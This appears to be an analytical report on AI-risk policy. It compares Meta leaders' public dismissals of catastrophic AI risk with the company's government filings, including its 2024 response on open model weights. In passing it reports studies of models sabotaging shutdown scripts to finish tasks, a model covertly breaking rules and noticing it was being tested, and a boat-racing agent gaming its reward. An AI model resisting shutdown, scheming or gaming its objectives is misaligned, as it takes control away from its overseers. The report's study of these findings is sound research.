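# Meta as a baseline: its leaders' statements on AI risk and its filings to governments

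## Public statements, government filings and Meta's place among AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems describe the dangers of those systems both publicly and to governments. Their leaders give interviews, write essays and sign open letters, while their policy staff answer government requests for advice and comment on bills. Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, appears to take much the same position in both settings. Its leaders have played down the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the company has asked governments not to restrict AI models that developers release for anyone to download.

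At several of Meta's competitors, what leaders say publicly about AI risk seems not to match what their companies tell governments. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all warned that AI could end in human extinction, yet critics accuse their companies of asking governments for very little. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list kept by the campaign group ControlAI, compares AI leaders' words with their firms' lobbying. One entry pairs a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with the charge that Anthropic lobbied against the enforcement of safety standards in California. ControlAI picks its examples to make a point, and this one is contestable. If the charge refers to the state's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic wrote to the governor in its final statement on the amended bill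 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company added that it was not certain.

*AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a broader survey by the maintainer of AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks these companies, similarly concluded that every American company at the frontier of AI opposed strong regulation to some degree. The companies mostly proposed investment in AI infrastructure, more government use of AI, light regulation and sometimes export controls. Anthropic was a partial exception, since it also recommended that governments build the capacity to test models and that developers meet transparency standards. The maintainer has firm views on what regulation should look like, and outsiders can't easily check the maintainer's impression that the companies are more hostile to rules in private.

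This account fits the period up to 2025 better than 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed case for regulation within five weeks. Amodei wanted a federal agency, patterned on the American aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. Hassabis proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman argued for an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. Axios had also heard that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was writing a memo of his own. Because these proposals are essays rather than government filings, they first change the comparison of public statements.

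### Consultations and filings

A consultation begins when a ministry or agency publishes questions with a deadline. In the United States the notice usually appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, as a "request for comment" or a "request for information". Anyone may answer, and respondents typically include companies, trade associations, universities, campaign groups and private citizens.

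At a large company, public-policy and legal staff normally write the response to a government consultation, with help from technical teams, and a policy executive approves it. The engineers may know little about what it contains. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warned that technical staff at DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft might not be fully aware of what their lobby teams were focusing on. A consultation response therefore records a position that several departments could agree on, which may not match the private opinion of anyone who worked on it, including the chief executive.

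Officials at the agency read the responses, sort them by theme and draw on them when they draft a report or a rule. If the agency is making a formal regulation, American administrative law requires it to address the significant comments, but it can ignore responses to a request for information. Agencies generally publish the responses, so companies write them knowing that journalists, rivals and researchers will read them too. Private conversations between lobbyists and senators don't enter the record, which limits any study that relies on documents.

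A filing is any document a company submits to a government or legislature to influence policy, such as a consultation response, a letter on a bill or written testimony. The statement-filing gap is the difference between the danger a company's leaders assert in public and either the danger named in its filings or the rules it asks for there. A company can have one kind of gap without the other. For example, a company whose leaders warn publicly about AI-designed pathogens might describe that danger to a regulator in equally alarming detail and then ask only for voluntary testing. It would have no gap on danger but a large gap on rules.

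### Kinds of risk and kinds of rule

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm short of that, such as a biological attack planned with AI's help or an attack on a power grid. People do not always distinguish the two. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an audience in 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk" but defined the phrase as a great many people harmed or killed, which is a catastrophic risk under these definitions. The distinction matters for Meta because someone can consider a machine takeover absurd and still worry about terrorists using a capable chatbot.

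An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Meta usually calls such models "open source", though stricter users of that term also expect a licence without restrictions and disclosure about the training data. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. A law that requires developers to be able to shut a model down, or to control who uses it, is therefore a much greater burden on a company that publishes weights than on one that sells access through its own servers.

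A binding rule is a legal duty with penalties for breaking it. Voluntary commitments are not binding rules, and technical standards are binding only if a law requires companies to follow them. Many requests that sound like regulation do not ask for binding rules. For example, a company that urges the government to hire more model evaluators is asking for a public service. It is asking for a binding rule only if it also wants developers to be required to submit their models.

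Federal preemption means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. Disputes over preemption are sometimes about which level of government should act. But in 2025 the United States had no general federal law on AI safety, so a company that asked Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them was asking for fewer binding rules. According to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, Meta and OpenAI supported preemption, Google supported it but also called for a light federal framework, and Anthropic opposed it.

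### Meta, LeCun and Zuckerberg

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on its social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of theirs by selling access to their models, so Meta loses much less revenue than they would by releasing a model for free. Its research arm, founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, had long published its work openly. In 2023 Meta began releasing the Llama models, first to researchers and then, from Llama 2 in July, to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

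Yann LeCun, who set up that research arm, shared the 2018 Turing Award with two other computer scientists for the methods behind modern AI. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, he told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). He gave technical reasons for this view, and he held it as a scientist with a long public record, not as Meta's policy spokesman.

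Zuckerberg founded Meta, runs it and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so his words bear more directly on what the company does. At the end of 2024, the newsletter Obsolete collected his remarks on AI risk in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said that nothing he or others in the field would work on in the next year came close to existential risk. The later statement is narrower because it covers only the following year.

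Zuckerberg's public stance on AI risk is unremarkable among the heads of very large companies. Obsolete found that Elon Musk was the only serving head of a technology giant to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's largest companies say in public about AI risks, found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but companies of every kind rarely mentioned misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Meta's statements are thus typical of a technology giant, and stand out only because Meta also builds general-purpose AI, whose developers tend to issue warnings.

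### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and LeCun's two fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

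Nobody senior at Meta signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose executives signed, then adds that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Roose separately noted that LeCun had not. The longer list of signatories includes at least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks, because people decline to sign open letters for many reasons. In LeCun's case, his remarks in Paris two weeks later removed the doubt. For Zuckerberg, the interviews are better evidence than the letter.

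By design, the sentence committed its signatories to no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, and that the short text was meant to unite people who disagreed about remedies. Some signatories were proposing remedies elsewhere. Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation earlier that month and had spoken in favour of a government licence for makers of the largest models.

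Sam Altman's later record shows that the gap between a company's public statements and its mild filings can also shrink because its chief executive becomes more optimistic in public, even if the filings stay the same. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As Obsolete points out, his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction.

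### The baseline argument

A mild filing proves little by itself, because lawyers edit these documents, officials expect a measured tone, and few companies invite rules that would cost them money. To tell whether a company's stated fears about AI have affected its filings, an observer needs a baseline, meaning filings from a company whose leaders have no such fears. Meta is the obvious candidate for this comparison.

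1. What a company writes in a filing depends on how much danger its leaders believe in, and on pressures that all developers share: the cost of compliance, the fear of delay, legal caution and the conventions of the genre.
2. Meta's leaders do not voice catastrophic concern. Its filings therefore show what the shared pressures produce when such concern is absent.
3. Meta is like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the respects that shape a filing. It trains general-purpose models at great expense, faces the same proposed laws and answers the same consultations.
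4. Leaders who believed that AI might kill everyone, and who let that belief guide their company's policy, would have the company name the danger to governments and ask for binding rules in proportion to it.
5. The filings of the companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe look much like Meta's, both in the dangers they name and in the binding rules they request.

The conclusion is that the fears these leaders express in public are not shaping what their companies ask of governments. The leaders need not be lying, since a sincere chief executive with an unpersuaded policy department would produce the same pattern. If Anthropic's filings, for example, turned out to differ from Meta's in the direction of Amodei's warnings, the size of the difference would roughly indicate how much his concern had influenced the company's requests. The fifth premise can be checked against the filings. An objector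 would probably start with the third, since Meta has its own commercial reasons for wanting open release.

Testing the fifth premise means asking what danger the writers or speakers assert and what binding rule they request or resist, whether the document is a podcast transcript or forty pages addressed to a federal agency.

In leaders' statements on AI risk, it matters whether the speaker asserts a danger as their own view or only reports that others are worried, and whether they place the danger in current models or in a future system. In government filings, silence has to count separately from opposition, and a request for federal preemption counts as resistance to state rules unless the company also asks for a federal rule at least as strict.

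The extinction statement gets the highest possible score on the first question and zero on the second, because its signatories asserted the gravest possible danger and requested no rule. LeCun's remarks in Paris score nearly the opposite, because he denied the grave danger but took a position on rules, telling his audience that it would be a mistake to regulate in a way that kept AI research "under lock and key".

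## Yann LeCun's arguments against existential risk

In his two best-known dismissals of existential risk, LeCun called it "preposterously ridiculous" in Paris on 13 June 2023 and "complete B.S." in a Wall Street Journal interview of 11 October 2024. TechSpot reported that the Journal had asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. The passage of the interview that Mind Matters reprinted has a narrower question, whether people should fear that AIs will "soon" grow so powerful that they become a hazard. LeCun also said in Paris that computers would certainly overtake people in intelligence, though TechSpot reported that he thought this could be many years or even decades away.

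Only one of his arguments depends on that timing, so the others, if sound, would still hold once a machine surpassed its makers.

### Planning, memory and the physical world

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun says they have no persistent memory, cannot really reason or plan, and do not understand the physical world. When a departing OpenAI researcher urged more work on controlling machines far smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed "a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He had been comparing AI to cats since at least February 2023, in a post that Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces.

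LeCun has backed the claim in talks with two calculations. The first assumes that each word a model produces has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, so an answer of *n* words has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying on course. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 words and about 0.004% after 1,000. The second compares the data a child takes in with the data used to train a model. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times the text used to train a large model of early 2024. An AI that wiped out humanity would have to carry out a long plan against opposition, and these figures suggest that a language model would be poorly suited to doing so.

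Bengio and Hinton had reached a different conclusion from the same systems. Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would match people's broad abilities. LeCun conceded in September that LLMs had surprised him but still told senators that human-level intelligence was out of reach.

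Evidence from 2025 on AI agents, meaning models that run commands, read the results and try again, counts against LeCun on planning. His first formula assumes that errors are permanent, but an agent can write a program, see a test fail and fix the fault. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. The length of the tasks that the best models completed half the time, measured by how long they took people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If errors compounded as LeCun's formula implies, that growth should have levelled off.

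His point about the physical world is harder to test with software tasks, and his examples were uneven. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), the printed transcript of his September 2023 appearance, he fairly cites robots' inability to clear a dinner table, but he also cites the absence of self-driving cars. In August 2023, California regulators had allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

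LeCun still rejects LLMs as a route to superintelligence. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, reported him calling them a "dead end". He may be right about that. But his argument rests on what models cannot yet do, so it needs checking again with each new generation, and the part about planning has held up badly.

### The wish to dominate

In Paris LeCun dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor reported. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. They argued that humans evolved a drive to dominate because status helped individuals in their social species survive and reproduce. They also argued that this drive is separate from intelligence and that engineers have no reason to build it into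 machines. LeCun often adds that the smartest people are rarely in charge.

This seems right as a reply to the robot villain of films, but Hinton's and Stuart Russell's arguments don't rely on any such drive. Hinton told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that a system able to set its own sub-goals would find some of them, such as getting more energy, useful for almost any purpose. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, put the point to LeCun on Facebook in October 2019, with a toy example.

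A robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby will switch it off first with probability *p*, unless the robot disables them. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them. So it does better by disabling the person whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. If the designer adds a penalty *c* for harming the person, the robot attacks only if *p* is greater than *c*, so a penalty of 1 or more prevents any attack. This is a good answer to the toy example. It also shifts the disagreement from what machines would try to do to whether designers can foresee every harmful route to a goal and set the right penalty for each. Russell thinks they can't, and this seems to be the main point on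 which the two men differ.

Researchers have since tested models in a situation close to the coffee robot's. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when explicitly told not to interfere. When two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), reran an earlier version of the test and told the models that shutdown took priority over the task, the interference stopped.

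The sabotage supports Russell's account of the mechanism, because the models interfered with the off switch to finish a dull task. But the problem was easy to fix, which supports LeCun, since a clearer instruction worked much as he said a safeguard term would. Neither experiment can show whether instructions written in advance would cover the conflicts that arise in long, open-ended work.

### Aircraft, off switches and guardrails

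LeCun's favourite comparison is the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, because nobody had invented it, and engineers later made jets extremely reliable. He expects AI to develop the same way. TechSpot reported his view that researchers might first build something as capable as a rat, which would still run in a data centre with an off switch. At each step people would find and fix faults. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said, according to Taylor.

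He also proposed a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One part of the system proposes a sequence of actions, a second part, the world model, predicts the outcome, and a third scores that outcome using a set of cost functions, some of which the designers fix permanently. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, and guardrails are included among the cost functions. An LLM produces one word after another, and its makers can only train it to behave well and hope that the training holds. LeCun told the senators that "objective-driven" systems would be more controllable and more secure than current ones, and that they would probably take about a decade.

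LeCun's design depends on a list of costs that is difficult to write. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, gave the senators an example from OpenAI, in which researchers wanted an AI player to win a boat race but rewarded it for points. In OpenAI's account, the boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while it crashed and caught fire, because that scored more than finishing. Ding added that in such accidents everyone may have been trying to do the right thing. LeCun's design has the advantage that engineers can inspect and change a written cost more easily than a trained habit. But a system that searches hard for the lowest cost will also search out any gaps the designers left in the list.

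Russell has a different objection to the aircraft comparison. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described his field's problem as keeping power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. That is the step-by-step improvement LeCun predicts. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, which a jet engine cannot do, and this makes it harder to know how much of the improvement would persist outside the laboratory.

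"You just don't build it" also assumes a single builder. Several companies and at least two governments are competing, and one that stops cannot be sure the others will. Bengio has argued that governments should fund a coordinated international effort on the scale of space exploration or nuclear fusion. Aviation history supports him in one respect, because jets became safe under public regulators who could ground them.

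### Control by a few companies

At the hearing, LeCun answered the charge of recklessness by arguing against proprietary AI. He described a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which people would read and do everything online through AI assistants that held most of human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he told Senator Jon Ossoff. The systems would have to speak every language and know every culture, he said, which no single company could manage, so the public would have to build them together, as volunteers build Wikipedia.

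LeCun's strongest political argument doesn't depend on any forecast about runaway AI. If a few firms decided what most people learn about the world, they would threaten democracy even if their systems always stayed under their control. Open-weight models are an obvious remedy because no single firm controls them after release.

LeCun's opponents mostly accept the danger but dispute that open release is the remedy. Ding told the committee that open release suited basic protocols better than powerful models, and that a company selling access through its own servers could at least set rules on use. LeCun answered that good people with AI greatly outnumber bad people with AI and have more resources. Bengio replied to that argument in *Reasoning through Arguments against Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2024). Someone who designs a pathogen can prepare in secret, he wrote, while defenders may need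 months to produce a vaccine, so superior numbers may not help in time.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude agents to do most of the work in a campaign of computer intrusions. Keeping the model's weights secret had not prevented the misuse, but Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy of a model.

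### The Senate testimony of September 2023

LeCun, a public sceptic of existential risk from AI, appeared as a witness for Meta before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. He submitted a five-page statement in advance, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023). In the parts about policy he uses "we" to mean Meta, and he lists the company's five principles for responsible AI, so Meta's staff probably contributed to the text.

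LeCun wrote nothing about extinction, loss of control or machines taking over, even to deny them, though three months earlier he had called such fears preposterous. He wrote that new technology makes people uneasy and added, "I can understand why". The misuses he named were phishing and misinformation.

His tone and his requests were mild. He asked democracies to agree on common AI standards, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House that summer, and he proposed no duties backed by penalties. He wanted American-led frameworks to offer an alternative to approaches that would curtail American innovation.

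Writing a statement for senators did not force LeCun to leave out his scepticism. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, put "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in the opening heading of his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that December (Ng, 2023). Ng was speaking for himself, whereas LeCun was speaking for Meta. One comparison can't establish a rule, but it raises a problem for using Meta as a baseline. If a company's preparation removed a strong opinion that AI is harmless, similar preparation at OpenAI or Anthropic could remove a strong opinion that it is deadly. A bland filing would then be weak evidence of what anyone at the company believed.

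LeCun was more forthcoming in the oral session. Senator Mark Warner, the chairman, asked whether the public should trust vendors to test their own systems, and LeCun replied, "that's why we have regulations". He gave the examples of driving assistance in cars and software that reads medical images. Warner concluded that LeCun was still leaving most decisions to companies. Benjamin Jensen, the third witness, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, and Ding wanted outside researchers to study models while developers were still training them.

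LeCun argues that governments should regulate applications and leave research and basic models alone. He told Warner that the released models were infrastructure and not particularly useful until someone customised them. Under that approach, a hospital system built on Llama would face medical rules, but Meta would have no legal duty to test Llama before publishing it. LeCun campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024 on the same principle, and Meta also resisted limits on release in its filing that year on open model weights.

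LeCun described Meta's voluntary testing to Senator Martin Heinrich. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had filtered the training data, had an independent team spend thousands of hours attacking the model, and offered rewards for reported flaws. He said Meta had vetted the people allowed to download the first LLaMA, but did not mention that the model had leaked. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already complained to Meta about the leak and accused the company of failing to do any "meaningful risk assessment" before release, according to Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*.

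### Scientist and company

LeCun's authority to speak for Meta was narrow even while he worked there. In his written testimony he said that his job did not involve developing products or policies. When Senator Ron Wyden asked about a bill on biased algorithms, LeCun said that its principles matched his thinking and Meta's, and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues who handled legislation. He gave similar answers to questions about liability law and intelligence agencies. Meta, not LeCun, answered the committee's follow-up questions in writing the next January.

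LeCun claimed to speak for both himself and Meta on open release. He told Ossoff that he was arguing, "personally and also Meta's policy", that openness made the basic technology safe. He added that governments should neither require open release nor regulate it "out of existence". His words are good evidence of the company's position on open release, but much weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg thought about superhuman machines.

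The two men's technical views had clearly diverged by 2025. Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and placed its founder, Alexandr Wang, above LeCun. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported on 11 November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave. On 19 November he confirmed that he would leave at the end of the year. Channels TV (2025) quoted him as saying he was leaving to found a company that would continue his research on advanced machine intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* added that Meta would remain a partner.

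LeCun was blunter in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, he said that the published test results for Llama 4, Meta's main model of 2025, had been "fudged a little bit", and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in those involved. LeCun had also said that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, and Capacity reported his complaint that the company had become "LLM-pilled". The chief scientist who assured the public that LLMs were too limited to be dangerous was therefore not building Meta's LLMs, and the people who were building them expected the technology to go much further than he did.

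In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that people should not listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in talking up their products. He was mainly answering forecasts of mass unemployment, though he also complained that talk of extinction was depressing teenagers (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). His suspicion is reasonable, but self-interest can't explain why Bengio and Russell, who are academics, or Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, share the executives' fear. LeCun also has a vested interest. Smith (2025) reported in December that his start-up, AMI Labs, was in talks that would value it at about $3.5 billion, and the company's selling point is that it will build the world models that LLMs lack.

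LeCun was publishing these views years before AMI Labs existed, so his financial interest in it is unlikely to be their source. For judging Meta, his motive matters less than the dates. LeCun was the company's most famous sceptic, but his statements can be compared with its filings only up to the end of 2025. Later filings have to be compared with the statements of Zuckerberg, who has staked the company on a technology that LeCun considers a dead end.

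## Meta's 2024 filing on open model weights

On 30 October 2023, six weeks after Yann LeCun urged senators not to regulate open release "out of existence", President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and report back to him. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecoms policy, ran the consultation. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 21 February with a deadline of 27 March.

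The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The consultation therefore covered loss of control, which LeCun thought absurd, and a company that agreed with him could tell the government so.

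The agency saw reasons for and against open release. Small firms, universities and hospitals could adapt models they could not afford to train. But nobody could monitor what people did with a downloaded copy, and the cost of retraining one for harmful purposes kept falling. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, said the accessibility that made these models useful "also poses serious risks". The agency asked some forty questions, including whether anyone could recall released weights and whether the government should support or restrict their availability. Meta, whose Llama 2 was one of the best-known open models, answered them in order over 48 pages.

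### Marginal risk and the phishing example

Much of Meta's case rested on marginal risk, the extra danger that a released model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and closed models. Meta's example was phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords or install malicious code. Phishing long predates language models. A model can write a convincing email, but the harm occurs when someone opens it and follows its instructions. Defences such as multifactor authentication work at that stage, whoever or whatever wrote the email, and language models are also good at detecting phishing. Meta concluded that governments should not restrict access to the models.

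The argument is weaker for mass emails than for a single one. A fraudster once had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and a tailored message to one. Meta mentioned that models could produce sophisticated emails at scale but did not explain why scale made no difference. NTIA took a different view in its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It judged that open weights might help cyberattackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception, and added that Llama 2 itself might have helped attackers obtain employees' login details.

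Meta took its method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which had appeared a month earlier. One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, was Meta's vice-president for AI research, though Meta did not mention this when it cited the paper. The paper includes a disclaimer that its authors' views are not necessarily those of their employers.

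Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for judging any particular misuse:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe how serious the problem already is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They called current research "insufficient" to measure the risks, but did not conclude that the risks were low. They also said that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong.

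The paper also worked through two cases. It rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. It found a "considerable" marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which had already harmed people. Anyone can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, some of these models run on a phone, and the developer cannot enforce any safeguard. The paper gives some support to Meta's phishing example, noting that email filters catch fraudulent messages whether or not a machine wrote them. But Meta did not mention the intimate images, the clearest case of open models increasing harm.

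Meta also went further than its source by telling the agency that open models were generally the safer option. Kapoor and colleagues had only warned against assuming that closed release is always safer. They wrote that their framework could not weigh benefits against risks, so it could not settle whether to release a model, and that it did not account for unforeseen dangers. In a footnote they excluded scenarios in which AI takes over, so the paper does not support LeCun's dismissals.

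The choice of comparison also matters, because if a company measures each new model against the last one released, every increase in risk can look small while the total grows. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% leave it 63% higher. NTIA accepted marginal risk as the right test, but it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute another one. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that companies have already released, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only once anyone can download it.

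The evidence at the time supported Meta's position on the most serious misuse. The agency found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could get from the internet. It expected that future models might give more, especially if their developers trained them on specialised data.

### Leaks and catching up

Meta argued that closed models gave only "an illusion of security". It said thieves could steal the weights, insiders could leak them, and users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Meta pointed to the recent arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. It also argued that if a closed model were stolen or leaked, only its developer would understand it well enough to limit the damage, whereas outsiders would already have studied an open one.

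The best-known leak of a language model's weights was that of Meta's first LLaMA. Like LeCun before the Senate, Meta did not mention the leak in its filing. It described the release as a careful first stage that let it learn from researchers' feedback.

Leaks show that closed models can escape. Publishing the weights makes their release certain and gives everyone access, whereas a thief might keep a stolen copy private. Meta's own precautions suggest that it thought secrecy was worthwhile. In July 2023, it and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Meta told the agency that it treated such weights as core intellectual property, limited access to staff who needed them for their jobs, and ran a programme to detect insider threats.

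Meta also argued that secrecy would soon be pointless because open models were catching up. Its example was Llama 2 beating OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, but GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2. The agency had asked how long open models typically took to match closed ones, which would have been a good way to test the claim. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate. It then listed things that affect how quickly a customer can get a model running, such as the customer's experience, which did not address the agency's question.

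In the same consultation, Caleb Withers (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that the delay might grow because of rising costs and greater secrecy at the leading developers. Meta's filing partly supports his point. Meta cited estimates that training a single model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and said that a company might then have no business reason to give the model away. Whether open models caught up therefore depended partly on decisions by a few rich companies, including Meta.

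If open models were catching up with closed ones, governments also had reason to worry, because a downloadable model would soon be able to do anything dangerous that a closed model could. NTIA therefore recommended that officials watch the best closed models for early warning and measure the "policymaking runway", its name for the time before open models gained the same abilities.

### What Meta conceded

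For a lobbying document, the filing is frank about what a developer gives up by publishing weights. Meta wrote that safety faults can be harder to fix in an open model because the developer cannot patch it like ordinary software. When the agency asked whether anyone could regain control of released weights, Meta said it knew of no technique that determined and well-resourced people could not defeat. It accepted that a skilled developer could remove a model's guardrails, and that a company selling access through its own servers can check the model's output and vet its users.

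Meta thought that outside scrutiny made up for this. After the release of Llama 2, developers had reported dozens of faults and requests, which Meta had used to improve its next models and a set of free safety tools called Purple Llama. Meta compared this with open-source software, whose community had found and fixed well-known security flaws such as Heartbleed, a hole in widely used encryption code. The comparison is only partly sound. Withers also told the agency that open weights have only some of the benefits of open-source software. People running servers with the Heartbleed flaw had good reason to install the fix because they were its potential victims, but a fraudster with an old copy of Llama 2 has no reason to install a safety filter.

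Meta wrote that hostile states and other malicious groups would use any technology that advanced their aims, and were likely to use open weights as well as closed models. It advised all developers to assume that their weights could reach these groups. It did not describe what the groups might do with a model, although the agency had asked specifically about threats to infrastructure, public health and defence.

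The agency then asked which of these risks was the most severe. Meta answered that it was American restrictions on open models at a time when other countries were promoting them. Meta had described hostile governments as a danger in its previous answer, but here it presented them as competitors that would gain if Washington acted on that danger. It cited the example of 5G, where it said unclear American rules had discouraged companies from taking part in writing standards and so helped the Chinese firm Huawei dominate the market.

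Meta also told the agency that not every model should be open, and that some very advanced models might go to researchers first. It had withheld Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta released a public demonstration and a research paper but gave the model only to a small group of researchers. It had also withheld a system that reconstructs images from recordings of brain activity, but gave no reason.

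Meta's decision not to release Audiobox fits badly with its phishing argument. A cloned voice, like a fraudulent email, does harm only when the victim believes it and acts, and telephone fraud is far older than AI. By the reasoning Meta applied to phishing, it should have released Audiobox and left the defence to banks and their customers. The decision makes sense under the full framework of Kapoor and colleagues, which takes existing defences into account. Email providers filter out much phishing, but most people have nothing comparable to warn them that a caller's voice is fake. Meta therefore judged risk more carefully in practice than its phishing example suggests.

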